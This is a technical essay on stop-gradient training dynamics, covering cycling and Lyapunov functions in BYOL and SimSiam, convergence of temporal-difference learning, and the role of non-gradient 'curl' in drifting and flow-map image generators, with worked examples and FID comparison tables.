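A blocked target acts much like another player, because it changes during training but not in order to lower the loss it appears in. A moving-average target is exactly another player, with its own loss. In the averaging version of TD that Lee and He analyse, the parameters θ take steps that lower the squared TD error with the copy θ′ held fixed. The copy takes steps that lower ½δ‖θ′ − θ‖² with θ held fixed, where δ sets how fast it follows. In BYOL, the encoder and predictor together are one player and the averaged encoder is the other. Plain stop-gradient is the limit in which the copy catches up instantly.

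BYOL differs from a GAN in that its copy only follows the other network. In a GAN, the opponent is trained to make the other network do worse, which can keep pushing it away. The copy in BYOL isn't trained to be hard to predict. We should therefore expect less cycling in BYOL than in a GAN, although the mathematics of games doesn't rule it out.

A small inward pull can be enough to stop a rotation from growing. Symplectic gradient adjustment, an algorithm by Balduzzi and colleagues, computes such a pull from the antisymmetric part of the derivative matrix. In the constructed circle, the pull is a multiple of (−x, −y). With steps of 0.1, a multiple just above 0.05 makes the parameters spiral in. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) covers the same split and algorithm at greater length.

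One could instead run gradient descent on half the squared speed, which for a loss built by the recipe means removing the stop-gradient. But Balduzzi and colleagues warn that this can lead to a fixed point that the original training would move away from. In the example with the attracting circle, it leads to the origin.

### Does self-supervised training really cycle?

Training can't go round in circles in the two-weight model of BYOL and SimSiam. As calculated earlier, weight decay makes the difference w² − p² shrink steadily toward zero. On a cycle, the difference would have to return to its starting value after each lap, which is possible only if it is zero throughout. The parameters would then have to stay on one of the lines p = w and p = −w, because the lines meet only at the origin, which is a fixed point. But the parameters can't cycle along a line, because they would have to pass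 through the same point in both directions, and the update at each point has only one direction.

The weights can't diverge either. If w is very large, then p is large too, because w² − p² is shrinking. Once |p| exceeds τ/ρ, the data push w toward zero, and so does weight decay. So every run of this model comes to rest. Without weight decay, w² − p² is constant, so each run stays on one branch of a hyperbola, and the same argument rules out cycles.

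BYOL's moving average adds a third weight, c. The difference w² − p² still decays, so on a cycle w and p would always have the same size, and neither could change sign. Reversing the signs of w and c together reverses both the prediction and the target, which leaves the dynamics the same, so we can assume w is positive. That leaves two cases, p positive and p negative.

If p is positive, raising c makes w grow faster, and raising w makes c grow faster. Once both are rising, neither can start to fall, because each keeps pushing the other up. A cycle would require both to rise together at some point and later fall, so there can be no cycle in this case. If p is negative, a positive c pushes w toward zero. Because c follows w, c becomes positive and stays positive, after which w only shrinks, so there can be no cycle in this case either. This agrees with the 10,000 runs simulated by Ponce and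 colleagues, all of which converged.

For encoders with many inputs and outputs, the question is open. Ponce and colleagues show that the matrix BᵀB − AAᵀ, which corresponds to w² − p², decays in the same way. Any cycle would have to keep this matrix at zero, but with many weights that condition leaves a large surface on which the parameters could still cycle. Ponce and colleagues write that they have not been able to prove convergence.

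Ponce and colleagues also trained real video encoders, using the code of V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They trained for 300,000 steps, or 1,000 passes through the data, once with plain stop-gradient and once with a moving average. In both runs the loss reached its lowest value early and was higher afterwards, and the size of the updates did not tend to zero. Accuracy at recognizing actions rose at first in both, then fell late in training with stop-gradient and levelled off with the moving average. They conclude that neither run converged.

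Noise explains the persistent updates as well as a cycle would, so they are not evidence of a cycle. The original V-JEPA recipe lowers the learning rate toward the end, but these runs kept it at 0.0001 throughout. At a constant learning rate, random batches keep the parameters moving even when training descends an ordinary loss. For example, on the loss ½θ² with learning rate η and gradient noise of standard deviation σ, the typical step shrinks to about ησ and stays there. The runs also used absolute error, whose derivative stays the same size however small the error is. Lowering the learning rate would not have distinguished noise from a cycle, since it shrinks the steps in both cases.

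Shaking around a fixed point should leave accuracy roughly level, so the fall in accuracy suggests a slow drift. But 1,000 passes through the same videos could also make an encoder worse through overfitting, which happens with true gradients too.

Better measurements could distinguish these explanations. One is the average update over very many batches with the parameters frozen. This average would be close to zero if the parameters were fluctuating around a fixed point, but not if they were circling or drifting. Another is the net distance the parameters travel over many steps. If 100 steps of equal length point in independent random directions, the net distance is about 10 step lengths, whereas on a wide circle it is close to 100. Comparing copies of the parameters saved over a long run would distinguish circling from drifting, because the parameters return to earlier values only if they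 are circling.

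## Can some other quantity be shown to fall?

The two-weight model always comes to rest, although its nominal loss can rise 24-fold on the way. If training could cycle, no quantity could fall throughout it, which is what a Lyapunov function must do. This model has no cycles, so it may have a Lyapunov function, even though its update is not the gradient of any loss.

### Why the symmetry test leaves room for one

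An update v is gradient descent on Φ only if v = −∇Φ at every setting of the parameters. With a million parameters, that is a million equations at each point. A Lyapunov function V has to satisfy only one inequality, ∇V · v < 0, at each point where v is not zero. The update can therefore point in any direction less than 90 degrees from steepest descent on V.

The difficulty is finding V. Take the earlier linear example whose derivative matrix has rows (1, −2) and (2, −3):

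dx/dt = x − 2y, dy/dt = 2x − 3y

Every path converges to the origin, but the squared distance x² + y² is not a Lyapunov function, because it rises at first from the point (1, 0). The function 7x² − 8xy + 3y² is a Lyapunov function, and its rate of change is −2(x² + y²). For a linear update, a quadratic function like this exists whenever all the growth rates have negative real parts, and it can be found by solving a standard matrix equation.

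### Steepest descent under another measure of distance

Steepest descent lowers a function as much as possible per unit of distance, so its direction depends on how one measures distance. A metric M is a symmetric matrix that defines the squared length of a small step a as aᵀMa, which must be positive for every nonzero step. Steepest descent on L then follows the direction −M⁻¹∇L and is also called natural gradient descent. When M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary gradient descent.

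Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove that if an update v lowers some differentiable L wherever v is not zero, then v is steepest descent on L under a suitable metric. The proof builds the metric. Write g for −∇L, and choose vectors uᵢ that span all the directions at right angles to v. Then take

M = ggᵀ/(g·v) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

Multiplying M by v removes every uᵢ term and leaves g, so v = M⁻¹g. The squared length of a step a is (a·g)²/(g·v) plus the sum of the (a·uᵢ)². This is positive for every nonzero step, because if every a·uᵢ is zero, then a is parallel to v, and a·g is not zero because v goes downhill.

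The earlier spiral, dx/dt = −x − y and dy/dt = x − y, shows the metric's effect when L is ½(x² + y²). At the point (1, 0), the update is (−1, 1) and g is (−1, 0). With u = (1, 1), M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so a step (a, b) has squared length 2a² + 2ab + b². The update then has length 1. A step straight toward the origin, (−1, 0), lowers L at the same rate but has length √2, so the update lowers L faster per unit length.

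For the spiral, the metric M has to change from point to point, unlike the constant metric of an optimizer that gives each parameter its own fixed step size. If M were the same everywhere, the growth rates at the origin would be real, but a spiral's are complex.

Shoji and colleagues also work out how distorted the metric has to be. If ψ is the angle between the update and ordinary steepest descent, the ratio of M's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is at least

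(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|)

For the spiral, ψ is 45 degrees and the ratio is about 5.8. The ratio grows without limit as ψ approaches 90 degrees, where the update stops lowering L.

This happens near a cycle. In the earlier example with an attracting circle at r = 1, the function (1 − r²)² falls everywhere except at the origin and on the circle. The smallest possible ratio is about 113 at r = 0.9 and about 10,000 at r = 0.99. On the circle, the function's gradient is zero but the parameters still move, and no metric can produce that movement from a zero gradient. No other function would help, because no function can keep falling all the way around a cycle.

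The theorem also covers small finite steps, and losses that fall only over a window of time. If L is always lower after m units of time, its average over the next m units falls continuously. Shoji and colleagues illustrate this with feedback alignment, which replaces some of the weights in backpropagation with fixed random ones. When they trained a small network on handwritten digits this way, the loss sometimes rose between steps, but its average fell.

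The falling quantity there was the training loss, so it was already known. The theorem assumes that some quantity falls but doesn't identify one. The nominal loss of BYOL and SimSiam can rise, so it doesn't qualify. Lowering a quantity also isn't always desirable. The runaway example with target 2θ lowers −θ² at every step, so it counts as steepest descent even though its parameter goes to infinity.

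### A potential for the two-weight model

In the two-weight model, the difference w² − p² decays to zero. Once it has, the predictor weight follows the cubic equation from before, which in general form is

dp/dt = −ρp³ + τp² − λp

The right-hand side is minus the derivative of

V(p) = ρp⁴/4 − τp³/3 + λp²/2

so along these paths training is gradient descent on V. With the values used before (ρ = 3, τ = 2, λ = 0.1), V is 0 at collapse and about −0.029 at the useful attractor. The nominal loss is 0 and 0.314, so the two functions rank the states in opposite orders. A run that starts at w = p = 0.1 moves steadily down V while its nominal loss climbs.

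V also leads to a Lyapunov function for runs whose weights start with different sizes. Write D for w² − p². The predictor's update is then −V′(p) + D(τ − ρp), and D shrinks at the rate 2λD. For any constant k, the function V(p) + kD² changes at the rate

−V′(p)² + V′(p)·D·(τ − ρp) − 4kλD²

Only the middle term can be positive, and the other two outweigh it if 16kλ exceeds (τ − ρp)². With the numbers above, k = 3 is large enough for every run that starts with p between 0 and 4/3, because p stays in that range. So a function with a simple formula falls on all these runs, even though the update is not the gradient of any function.

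It would be easy to read too much into the ranking. Suppose we describe the weight by its logarithm, q = ln p. The same motion is then gradient descent in q on a different function:

ρp²/2 − τp + λ ln p

| State | p | Nominal loss | V(p) | Potential for ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 0 | 0 | 0 | Falls without limit |
| Saddle | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.00005 | −0.40 |
| Useful attractor | 0.612 | 0.314 | −0.029 | −0.71 |

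Both potentials fall along exactly the same paths, but the second is far lower at collapse than at the useful attractor. V ranks the two the other way, though its ranking reverses when weight decay is strong. The useful attractor exists for λ up to 1/3, but V is negative there only for λ below about 0.296. In both potentials, each attractor lies below the saddle, and this determines where a run goes. Which attractor is lower has no effect on a noiseless run, because it can't cross from one side of the saddle to the other.

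### Encoders with many directions

Halvagal and colleagues look for a hidden loss in a larger model. They don't train the predictor. Instead, they set it from the correlation matrix of the representations, so that it multiplies each independent direction m of the representation by a number μₘ that grows with the variance in that direction. In these directions, the squared-error loss becomes

½ Σₘ (μₘz₁ₘ − sg(z₂ₘ))²

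where z₁ₘ and z₂ₘ are the two views' representations along direction m. They call this an implicit loss. It still contains a stop-gradient, so its value need not fall, and it is zero if the representations are zero. But it separates the directions. For a linear encoder with Gaussian inputs, and with the two views averaged as if they were equal, each direction changes at a rate proportional to

μₘ(1 − μₘ)zₘ

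Each μₘ therefore moves toward 1, so Σ(1 − μₘ)² is a Lyapunov function. Lowering it pushes the variance in every direction toward a fixed level, much as VICReg does with an explicit penalty on low variance.

The formula also shows that weak directions learn slowly because of the factor μₘ. Halvagal and colleagues designed a loss that removes this factor, which sped up early training and let them train without a moving-average target. The derivation doesn't fully cover real networks. For a nonlinear encoder, it guarantees only that the representations as a whole don't move against the predicted direction. It also leaves out weight decay, which makes collapse an attractor in the two-weight model.

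Arbel and colleagues include a similar penalty, of strength λ, in their model with an always optimal linear predictor. Let N be the matrix of average products of features within each view, summed over the two views, and let C be the corresponding matrix between views. (They write Σ for C.) Their Lyapunov function is

⅓ Tr((N + λI)³) − ½ Tr(C²)

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The second term rewards features that the two views share, and the first penalizes large ones.

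With a single feature, N is a number n and C is cn, where c is the correlation between the views. The function becomes ⅓(n + λ)³ − ½c²n². For c = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, it is 0.0003 at collapse, 0.0005 at the saddle and −0.0096 at the useful attractor. The metric is also a number, so the update to the encoder is the negative gradient of the function multiplied by λ/(2(n + λ)²).

Arbel and colleagues use this function to prove that every run converges to an equilibrium, provided the canonical correlations are all different and the data meet a mild condition. Ponce and colleagues could not prove this for a predictor that is itself being trained. Showing that the function falls is not enough, because rotating an equilibrium gives another one, and a run could keep drifting along a family of equilibria ever more slowly. Arbel and colleagues rule this out with an inequality that bounds how flat the function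 can be near an equilibrium. The proof does not rule out collapse, which is also a local minimum of this function.

A related result comes from reinforcement learning, where a program can learn a representation of its current state by predicting the representation of the next state. In *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) study the case where each state has its own list of k adjustable numbers, which forms one row of a matrix Φ. The predictor is linear and always optimal, and there is no weight decay.

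Their first result is that ΦᵀΦ never changes. It could change only if the predictor's errors were correlated with its inputs, and an optimal predictor's errors aren't, because otherwise it could still improve. So the columns of Φ can turn but can't shrink or merge. The two-weight model without weight decay is an extreme case, since at the optimal p = τ/ρ the encoder weight doesn't move at all.

Their second result is about a quantity that rises, so that minus it falls. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities between states. The quantity is the sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀTΦ, and it measures how much of the transition structure the representation captures. It never falls if three further conditions hold:

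- T is symmetric.
- The states are sampled uniformly.
- The columns of Φ start at right angles to each other, with length 1.

Its maximum is reached when the columns span the k eigenvectors of T with the largest eigenvalues, ignoring sign.

Reaching such a maximum does not rule out collapse, as a two-state example shows. The program switches states with probability 0.9 and stays put with probability 0.1, and k = 1. The eigenvectors of T are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −0.8. The quantity reaches its maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but the representation has collapsed there because both states have the same one. At (1, −1) the quantity is only 0.64, but the representation tells the states apart. Runs that start within about 42 degrees of (1, −1), in either direction, converge to it, and almost all others converge to a constant output. (Tang and colleagues write that a run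 starting near (1, −1) ends at a third kind of rest point, but their own theorem rules this out because the quantity is zero there.) When k is 2 or more, the conserved matrix makes a fully constant output impossible.

When T isn't symmetric, the quantity can fall. In simulations of 100 random problems, it fell in some runs, although it usually ended well above its starting value. On a three-state problem that Tang and colleagues designed to be difficult, it hardly rose. They fixed this by training two representations, one to predict forward in time and the other backward. A matching quantity then never falls as long as each column of T adds up to 1, as each row always does. This condition is weaker than symmetry.

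### Temporal-difference learning

In TD learning, a simpler quantity, the squared distance to the solution, falls if the value estimates are linear and the training data come from the policy being evaluated. The diverging examples lacked this guarantee.

Let e(s) be the current estimate for state s minus the estimate at the solution θ*. By the definition of the TD update, the average update v satisfies

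(θ* − θ) · v = E[e(s)² − γe(s)e(s′)]

In the long run, a program arrives at each state as often as it leaves it, so e(s)² and e(s′)² have the same average. The right-hand side then equals

f(θ) = (1 − γ)E[e(s)²] + ½γE[(e(s′) − e(s))²]

The first term measures the size of the errors, and the second measures how much they differ between successive states. Neither can be negative, so the squared distance ‖θ − θ*‖² falls at the rate 2f(θ). In the earlier two-state example, which updated only the first state, e(s) = w and e(s′) = 2w. With γ = 0.9, the right-hand side of the first equation is −0.8w², so the distance to the solution grows.

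Liu and Olshevsky prove that f is the loss whose gradient TD splits. They describe TD as attempting, on average, to minimize f, but f can rise during training. This happens in the earlier cycle of three states with γ = 0.9 if the states have the features (1, 0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (0, −0.2), and the first weight starts correct while the second starts off by 1. Then f rises from 0.029 to 0.031 before it decays, even though the squared distance to the solution falls the whole time.

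If the policy is reversible, like the earlier random walk, f falls as well. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves that the average update is then exactly −½∇f. The full gradient of f contains two kinds of cross term. One multiplies the error at the next state by the derivative of the estimate at the current state, and the other multiplies the error at the current state by the derivative of the estimate at the next state. TD includes only the first kind. When each move is as common as its reverse, the two kinds have the same average, so omitting the second doesn't change the direction of the average update. The loss found earlier for the random walk is ½f plus a constant.

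Ollivier's theorem also holds for nonlinear estimates, with e(s) measured from the true value of each state. The updates descend a measure of the estimates' distance from these true values, even though the program never has access to them. This rules out the spiral example of divergence for a reversible policy, whose transition matrix can't rotate the targets that way.

But reversibility requires the program to be able to undo every move, which is realistic for a walk through a network of rooms but not for most games. It depends on the environment as well as the policy, so one generally can't check it from the policy alone. Even with reversibility, a nonlinear estimate may settle in a local minimum of f.

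### Does training really optimize something hidden?

Some researchers conclude from results like these that stop-gradient training has a sensible objective after all. *The Edge of Orthogonality* (Richemond, Tam and colleagues, 2023) interprets BYOL's update as a gradient step under a constraint that keeps the features at right angles to each other, as in principal component analysis. The predictor and the moving average enforce the constraint approximately. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) describes BYOL and SimSiam as approximately maximizing entropy, which spreads out their representations.

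The opposite view is that falling quantities exist only in carefully chosen special cases. As a statement about existence, this is wrong. Suppose training follows a smooth update and converges exponentially fast to a fixed point from everywhere nearby. For each starting point θ, add up the squared speed over the rest of the path:

V(θ) = ∫₀^∞ ‖v(θ(t))‖² dt

This total falls at the rate ‖v‖² because it includes only the part of the path that remains, so it is a Lyapunov function. For a true gradient flow, it equals the loss at θ minus the loss at the end of the path.

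This construction makes the claim that training has a hidden objective nearly uninformative. A falling quantity exists wherever training settles quickly enough, even if the run is collapsing to a useless solution. Calculating V(θ) requires knowing where training goes from θ, so V can't be used to predict that. Because the construction treats each attractor separately, it also gives no reason to prefer one attractor to another.

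The cases above are special because each has a formula that one can evaluate before training. Arbel and colleagues used theirs to prove that every run converges, and Ollivier's shows when nonlinear TD can't diverge. But the formulas for self-supervised learning require a linear predictor, and those for large models also require that the predictor always be optimal or be set by a rule. BYOL trains a nonlinear predictor with noisy, finite steps against a moving average, and nobody has proved that a quantity with such a formula falls there. Step size alone can matter, because Tang and colleagues saw partial collapse in simulations with finite steps, although their conservation law rules it out in continuous time.

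Sometimes one can prove convergence without first finding a quantity that falls. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* does this for four flow-map losses by solving for the whole course of training in an idealized model of unlimited capacity. For three of the losses, the learned map at any point in training follows the true map up to a hand-off time and the untrained map after that. Training moves the hand-off time toward the end of the path, and the part that still relies on the untrained map shrinks exponentially. For the fourth loss, the learned map follows the untrained map first and then the true map. All the results except the one for MeanFlow assume that the model has already learned the velocity field.

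For a real encoder, it is easier to show that training does not minimize a proposed objective than to show that it does. At any saved checkpoint, one can take the dot product of the proposed objective's gradient with the average update over many batches. If the dot product is clearly positive at even one checkpoint, small training steps raise the objective there, so training is not steepest descent on it under any metric.

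## Does the part of the update that is not a gradient help?

The part of the update that is not a gradient is the antisymmetric part of the update's derivative matrix, which much of the literature calls curl. The natural experiment is to remove it and leave everything else unchanged, but removing it usually also changes the size of the update or the places where the update is zero. Three recent lines of work vary it in different ways, using drifting models (a type of image generator), flow maps, and networks in which some weights learn with the wrong sign.

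### Drifting models

Most recent image generators turn noise into an image in many small steps. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, introduced a generator that needs only one, because the gradual movement happens during training instead. The generator turns noise into a sample x, and its loss is

‖x − sg(x + V(x))‖²

where V(x), the drift, is the direction in which the sample should move. This is the earlier construction that realizes any field, applied to samples instead of parameters. The drift is the difference between an attraction and a repulsion:

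V(x) = E_p[k(x,y)(y − x)] / E_p[k(x,y)] − E_q[k(x,y)(y − x)] / E_q[k(x,y)]

Here p is the distribution of real images, q is the distribution of generated ones, and the kernel k gives nearby images more weight. When p and q match, the terms cancel and the samples stop moving.

With this method, Deng and colleagues reached an FID of 1.54 on ImageNet, against 1.72 for the best earlier one-step method in their comparison. FID, the usual score for image generators, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

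Drifting has a trivial minimum too. If every sample sits at the same point, the repulsion is zero, and at a peak of the smoothed data density the attraction is zero as well. A model with one parameter shows why training doesn't stay there. Let the data be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let the kernel be Gaussian with width 1, and let the generator multiply standard normal noise by s. Up to a constant factor, training moves s at the rate

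ds/dt = s/(1 + s²) − s/2

and the nominal loss is the square of this rate. It is zero both at s = 0, where the output is constant, and at s = 1, which is correct. Near collapse, s grows at a rate of ½, so training leaves that minimum and settles at the correct one, while the nominal loss rises to about 0.02 on the way and then falls. Gradient descent on the nominal loss would instead send every s below about 0.49 to zero. With only one parameter there is no curl, so curl can't be what prevents the collapse. The stop-gradient prevents it by making the collapsed fixed point unstable.

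Deng and colleagues also tested how much the balance between attraction and repulsion matters. Multiplying the attraction by 1.5 raised the FID from 8.46 to 41.05, doubling it gave 86.16, and removing the repulsion gave 177.14. All three changes stop the drift from vanishing when generated and real images match, but none removes the curl. A drift that was built differently but still vanishes in that case did about as well as the original.

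### How normalization adds curl

Franz and colleagues trace the curl to the two denominators in V. When the kernel depends only on distance, k(x,y)(y − x) is the gradient with respect to x of another function of distance, which they call the sharp kernel k♯. Each numerator is an average of these gradients, so it is also a gradient and has no curl. Dividing it by a denominator that varies with x generally introduces curl.

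With data points at (1, 0) and (0, 2) and a sample at the origin, the attraction is w₁(1, 0) + w₂(0, 2), where the weights add up to 1. Deng and colleagues use a Laplace kernel, exp(−r) for distance r, which gives weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Moving the sample up shifts weight to the upper point and lowers the rightward pull at a rate of w₁w₂, or 0.20. Moving the sample right shifts weight to the right-hand point just as fast, but lowers the upward pull at a rate of 0.39, because the upper point is twice as far away. The two cross derivatives differ, so the attraction has curl.

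With a Gaussian kernel, exp(−r²/2), the weights respond to movement in proportion to distance. Moving up now shifts the weights twice as fast as moving right, which makes up for the difference, and both cross derivatives are about −0.30. Among kernels that depend only on distance, only the Gaussian always makes the two cross derivatives equal.

The repair is to divide by the average of k♯ instead of the average of k. If A_p and A_q are the averages of k♯ over real and generated images, each half of the drift becomes ∇A/A, which is the gradient of log A. The whole drift is then minus the gradient of

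log(A_q(x)/A_p(x))

and one can train on the average of this number over the generated samples. For a Laplace kernel of width σ, k♯ is σ(r + σ)k. For a Gaussian, k♯ is proportional to k, so the original drift needs no repair.

The repaired drift is a gradient only with respect to one sample's position, with A_q held fixed. But A_q changes whenever the generator does, and the new loss still needs a stop-gradient on A_q. Franz and colleagues point out that training therefore descends a loss landscape that keeps changing.

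Applying the symmetry test to several samples at once reveals the remaining asymmetry. Put three generated samples on a line at 0, 1 and 3, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Moving the second sample changes the first one's drift at a rate of −0.15, but moving the first changes the second one's drift at a rate of −0.07. As in UMAP, each sample's repulsion has its own scale, here set by how crowded its surroundings are. Stéphanovitch and Aamari (2026), in *Convergence rates for generative drifting flows*, prove more generally that, even with a Gaussian kernel, drifting is not a Wasserstein gradient flow (steepest descent when distance measures how far probability must move) of any smooth function of the generated distribution. If the drift is chosen to be such a gradient, the parameter updates are ordinary gradient descent on the corresponding mismatch between distributions, as *Gauss-Newton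 drifting extends natural gradient descent* (2026) explains.

Comparing the original drift with the repaired one tests only the effect of the curl in the space of images, because the full update remains non-gradient in both versions.

### Image quality with and without the curl

Without its denominators, the drift is the gradient of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of the difference between distributions. According to Franz and colleagues, Deng and colleagues found that training on the MMD did not work well enough. They saw the stop-gradient's extra freedom as the advantage of drifting, because it allows a normalization that no loss can reproduce. The normalization has an obvious use, since the unnormalized pull fades far from the data, where samples have the farthest to move.

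The ablation by Deng and colleagues gives only partial support for this. They started from an older kernel-based generator with an FID of 214.6. Computing the drift on features from a pretrained image encoder lowered the FID to 18.61, and three more changes, including the normalized drift, lowered it to 8.46. Most of the gain came from the features, and the last step doesn't isolate the effect of the normalization or the curl.

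Franz and colleagues compared the drifts directly. They also found that the original code multiplies the drift by an extra factor that depends on position, so they tested both the formula and the code:

| Drift | Curl in image space | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, exact formula | Yes | 10.95 | 48.65 | – |
| Laplace, original code | Yes | 45.02 | 75.69 | 8.67 |
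| Laplace, repaired | No | 29.12 | 54.57 | 9.35 |
| Gaussian, original code | Yes | 37.62 | 64.87 | – |
| Gaussian, as a loss | No | 7.21 | 30.57 | 9.43 |

All entries are FIDs at the best kernel width. The ImageNet figures come from single runs, and Deng and colleagues reported the 8.67.

Franz and colleagues conclude that good images don't require the curl. The Gaussian rows support this, since the best scores on both small datasets come from a drift with no curl. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that removing the curl does no harm. With the Laplace kernel, the exact formula beat its repaired version on both small datasets. The gap on MNIST is large, though the repaired version's score had a standard deviation of 10.57 over three runs. The exact formula was also slightly ahead on ImageNet.

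Even these differences may have little to do with curl, because changing the denominator also changes the drift's strength. Far from the data, the original Laplace drift keeps growing with distance, while the repaired one stays bounded. The extra factor in the code also changes the drift's strength. If a and b are the two denominators in V, the factor is ab/(a + b)². It is ¼ where they are equal but about 0.01 where one is a hundred times the other, so the drift is weakest where the generator puts far too many samples. This weakness would explain the original code's poor scores on the small datasets at least as well as its curl does.

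The curl is also small in the one case where someone has measured it. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Finite-Particle Convergence Rates for Conservative and Non-Conservative Drifting Models*, split a two-dimensional Laplace drift at the start of training into a gradient and a remainder. The remainder accounted for 0.9% of the field's total squared size. Drifting seems to work because of the normalization and the equilibrium at matching distributions, and the curl seems to be a by-product of the normalization.

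### How fast the two kinds of drift converge

Stéphanovitch and Aamari study drifting with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible generator, on a space that wraps around at its edges. Let β be the smoothness of the target's log-density, roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After training time t, the worst case over such targets can't be better than a constant times

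- (log t)^(−β) for the Gaussian kernel;
- t^(−2β/(d+1)) for the Laplace kernel in d dimensions.

A rough calculation explains both bounds. A kernel blurs fine detail, so the drift hardly responds to it. A Gaussian kernel shrinks a ripple of frequency n by a factor exponential in n², so after time t the ripples with n above about √(log t) remain. In a target of smoothness β, these ripples can have size n^(−β), and the divergence depends on the square of that size, which gives (log t)^(−β). A Laplace kernel blurs less, so correcting a ripple of frequency n takes time of order n^(d+1), and the same reasoning gives the second bound.

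So the drift with curl has the more favourable limit, although the limit doesn't guarantee that it converges that fast. The difference also appears in one dimension, where a field can't have curl, so it comes from how the kernels blur. Stéphanovitch and Aamari propose averaging the drift over a continuous range of kernel widths, with more emphasis on the narrow ones, a remedy that also has nothing to do with curl. They prove that the averaged drift converges exponentially for smooth targets close enough to a uniform or standard normal distribution.

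Balasubramanian instead studies how much drift remains when training uses a finite number N of samples. For the curl-free version, the root-mean-square drift, averaged over a training time of N, falls like N^(−1/(d+4)). In two dimensions, halving it takes 64 times as many samples. This rate assumes that samples don't become too isolated, which fails for a Gaussian starting distribution when the kernel narrows as N grows. For the Laplace drift, the bound is a sum of several error terms that doesn't reduce to a single power of N. It avoids the problem with isolated samples but has an extra error where the data and the generated samples differ in their typical distances. Balasubramanian concludes that neither version is better in every case. For both, a small remaining drift does not prove that the generated distribution is close to the data.

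However, giving up the gradient property can make convergence worse. *On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models* (2026) analyses a drift that resembles the gradient flow of an optimal-transport distance but is not the gradient of any loss between distributions, except under a very implausible condition. When the data and the generated samples form distant clusters that don't overlap, this drift lacks the good convergence expected from the true gradient flow.

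### SGFlow and MeanFlow

With flow maps, the stop-gradient matters a great deal. Many generators learn a velocity v(t, x) and carry noise to data by following it in small steps. A flow map f(t, u, x) jumps directly from x at time t to the place where the path will be at time u. Starting a little further along the same path doesn't change the destination, so the true map satisfies

∂ₜf + (∂ₓf)v = 0

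One could train f by minimizing the average square of the left-hand side, but v is unknown. What training does have is the velocity of a randomly drawn pair of noise and data, which equals v only on average. In one dimension, if this random velocity has variance W, using it in place of v turns the expected square into

(∂ₜf + (∂ₓf)v)² + W(∂ₓf)²

The extra term penalizes maps that stretch, so training without the stop-gradient biases MeanFlow toward maps that produce too little spread.

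In the earlier example from Goldstein and colleagues, training without stop-gradient ended with the right mean but a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 1. Stop-gradient blocks the derivative through which the extra term would act, so the correct solution is the only fixed point.

Goldstein and colleagues' method, SGFlow, subtracts the extra term. It estimates this term using the model's velocity estimate v̂ inside a stop-gradient, and trains v̂ on cases where the start and end times are equal. They prove that the resulting fixed points are the same as if the velocity v were known.

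Their proof that SGFlow has curl needs only two parameters. Fix one data point with velocity d, and suppose the model has ∂ₜf = 0, ∂ₓf = θ₁ and v̂ = θ₂. The loss is then

(θ₁d)² − (θ₁(d − sg(θ₂)))²

Its derivative is 2θ₁θ₂(2d − θ₂) with respect to θ₁ and zero with respect to θ₂. Differentiating each with respect to the other parameter gives 4θ₁(d − θ₂) and 0. These differ unless θ₁ is zero or the velocity estimate is correct (θ₂ = d).

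The example leaves out the part of training that fits θ₂ to the velocity d. Adding it as (θ₂ − d)² doesn't change the asymmetry. θ₂ moves to d on its own, and θ₁ responds to θ₂ without influencing it, so the curl doesn't make the parameters circle. If we remove the stop-gradient, θ₂ moves at the rate 2(θ₁² − 1)(θ₂ − d), which drives it away from the correct velocity when |θ₁| > 1. The nominal loss has no minimum, since a large θ₁ and a sufficiently wrong θ₂ can make it arbitrarily negative.

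The benefit here comes from having the right fixed point. If v were known, for instance from a pretrained, frozen velocity network, ordinary gradient descent on the exact loss would have the same fixed point and no curl. The curl appears because SGFlow learns the velocity and the map at the same time and lets information pass only from the velocity to the map.

The image results on CIFAR-10 don't test this directly, since Goldstein and colleagues trained no version without stop-gradient. These are the FIDs for different numbers of sampling steps:

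| Method | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching (learns only v) | >100 | 84.39 | 4.51 | 3.97 |
| MeanFlow | 8.67 | 5.26 | 5.12 | 4.07 |
| Lagrangian map matching | 26.21 | 4.08 | 3.37 | 3.20 |
| SGFlow | 37.29 | 4.00 | 3.87 | 3.85 |

Every method except flow matching uses stop-gradients. SGFlow has the best FID only at 10 steps, where it leads by just 0.08. At one step, its FID is more than four times MeanFlow's. Goldstein and colleagues note that MeanFlow with stop-gradient also has correct fixed points, so correct fixed points don't explain which method makes better images.

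### Weights that learn with the wrong sign

The cleanest test of curl doesn't involve stop-gradient. In *Curl Descent*, Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025) trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network, but reversed the sign of the gradient update for all weights leaving certain neurons. They were motivated by the brain, where the same local signals can strengthen one connection and weaken another. When both signs are present, the update is not the gradient of any function. But it is zero exactly where the gradient is zero, so it has the same fixed points as gradient descent, and only their stability can change.

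With one weight per layer, the student has to match a product s, and its error is e = s − w₁w₂. Reversing the second weight gives

dw₁/dt = w₂e, dw₂/dt = −w₁e

and the error changes at the rate −(w₂² − w₁²)e. The first weight corrects the error while the second makes it worse, so a solution is stable only if w₂ is larger in size than w₁. Half of the solutions lose their stability.

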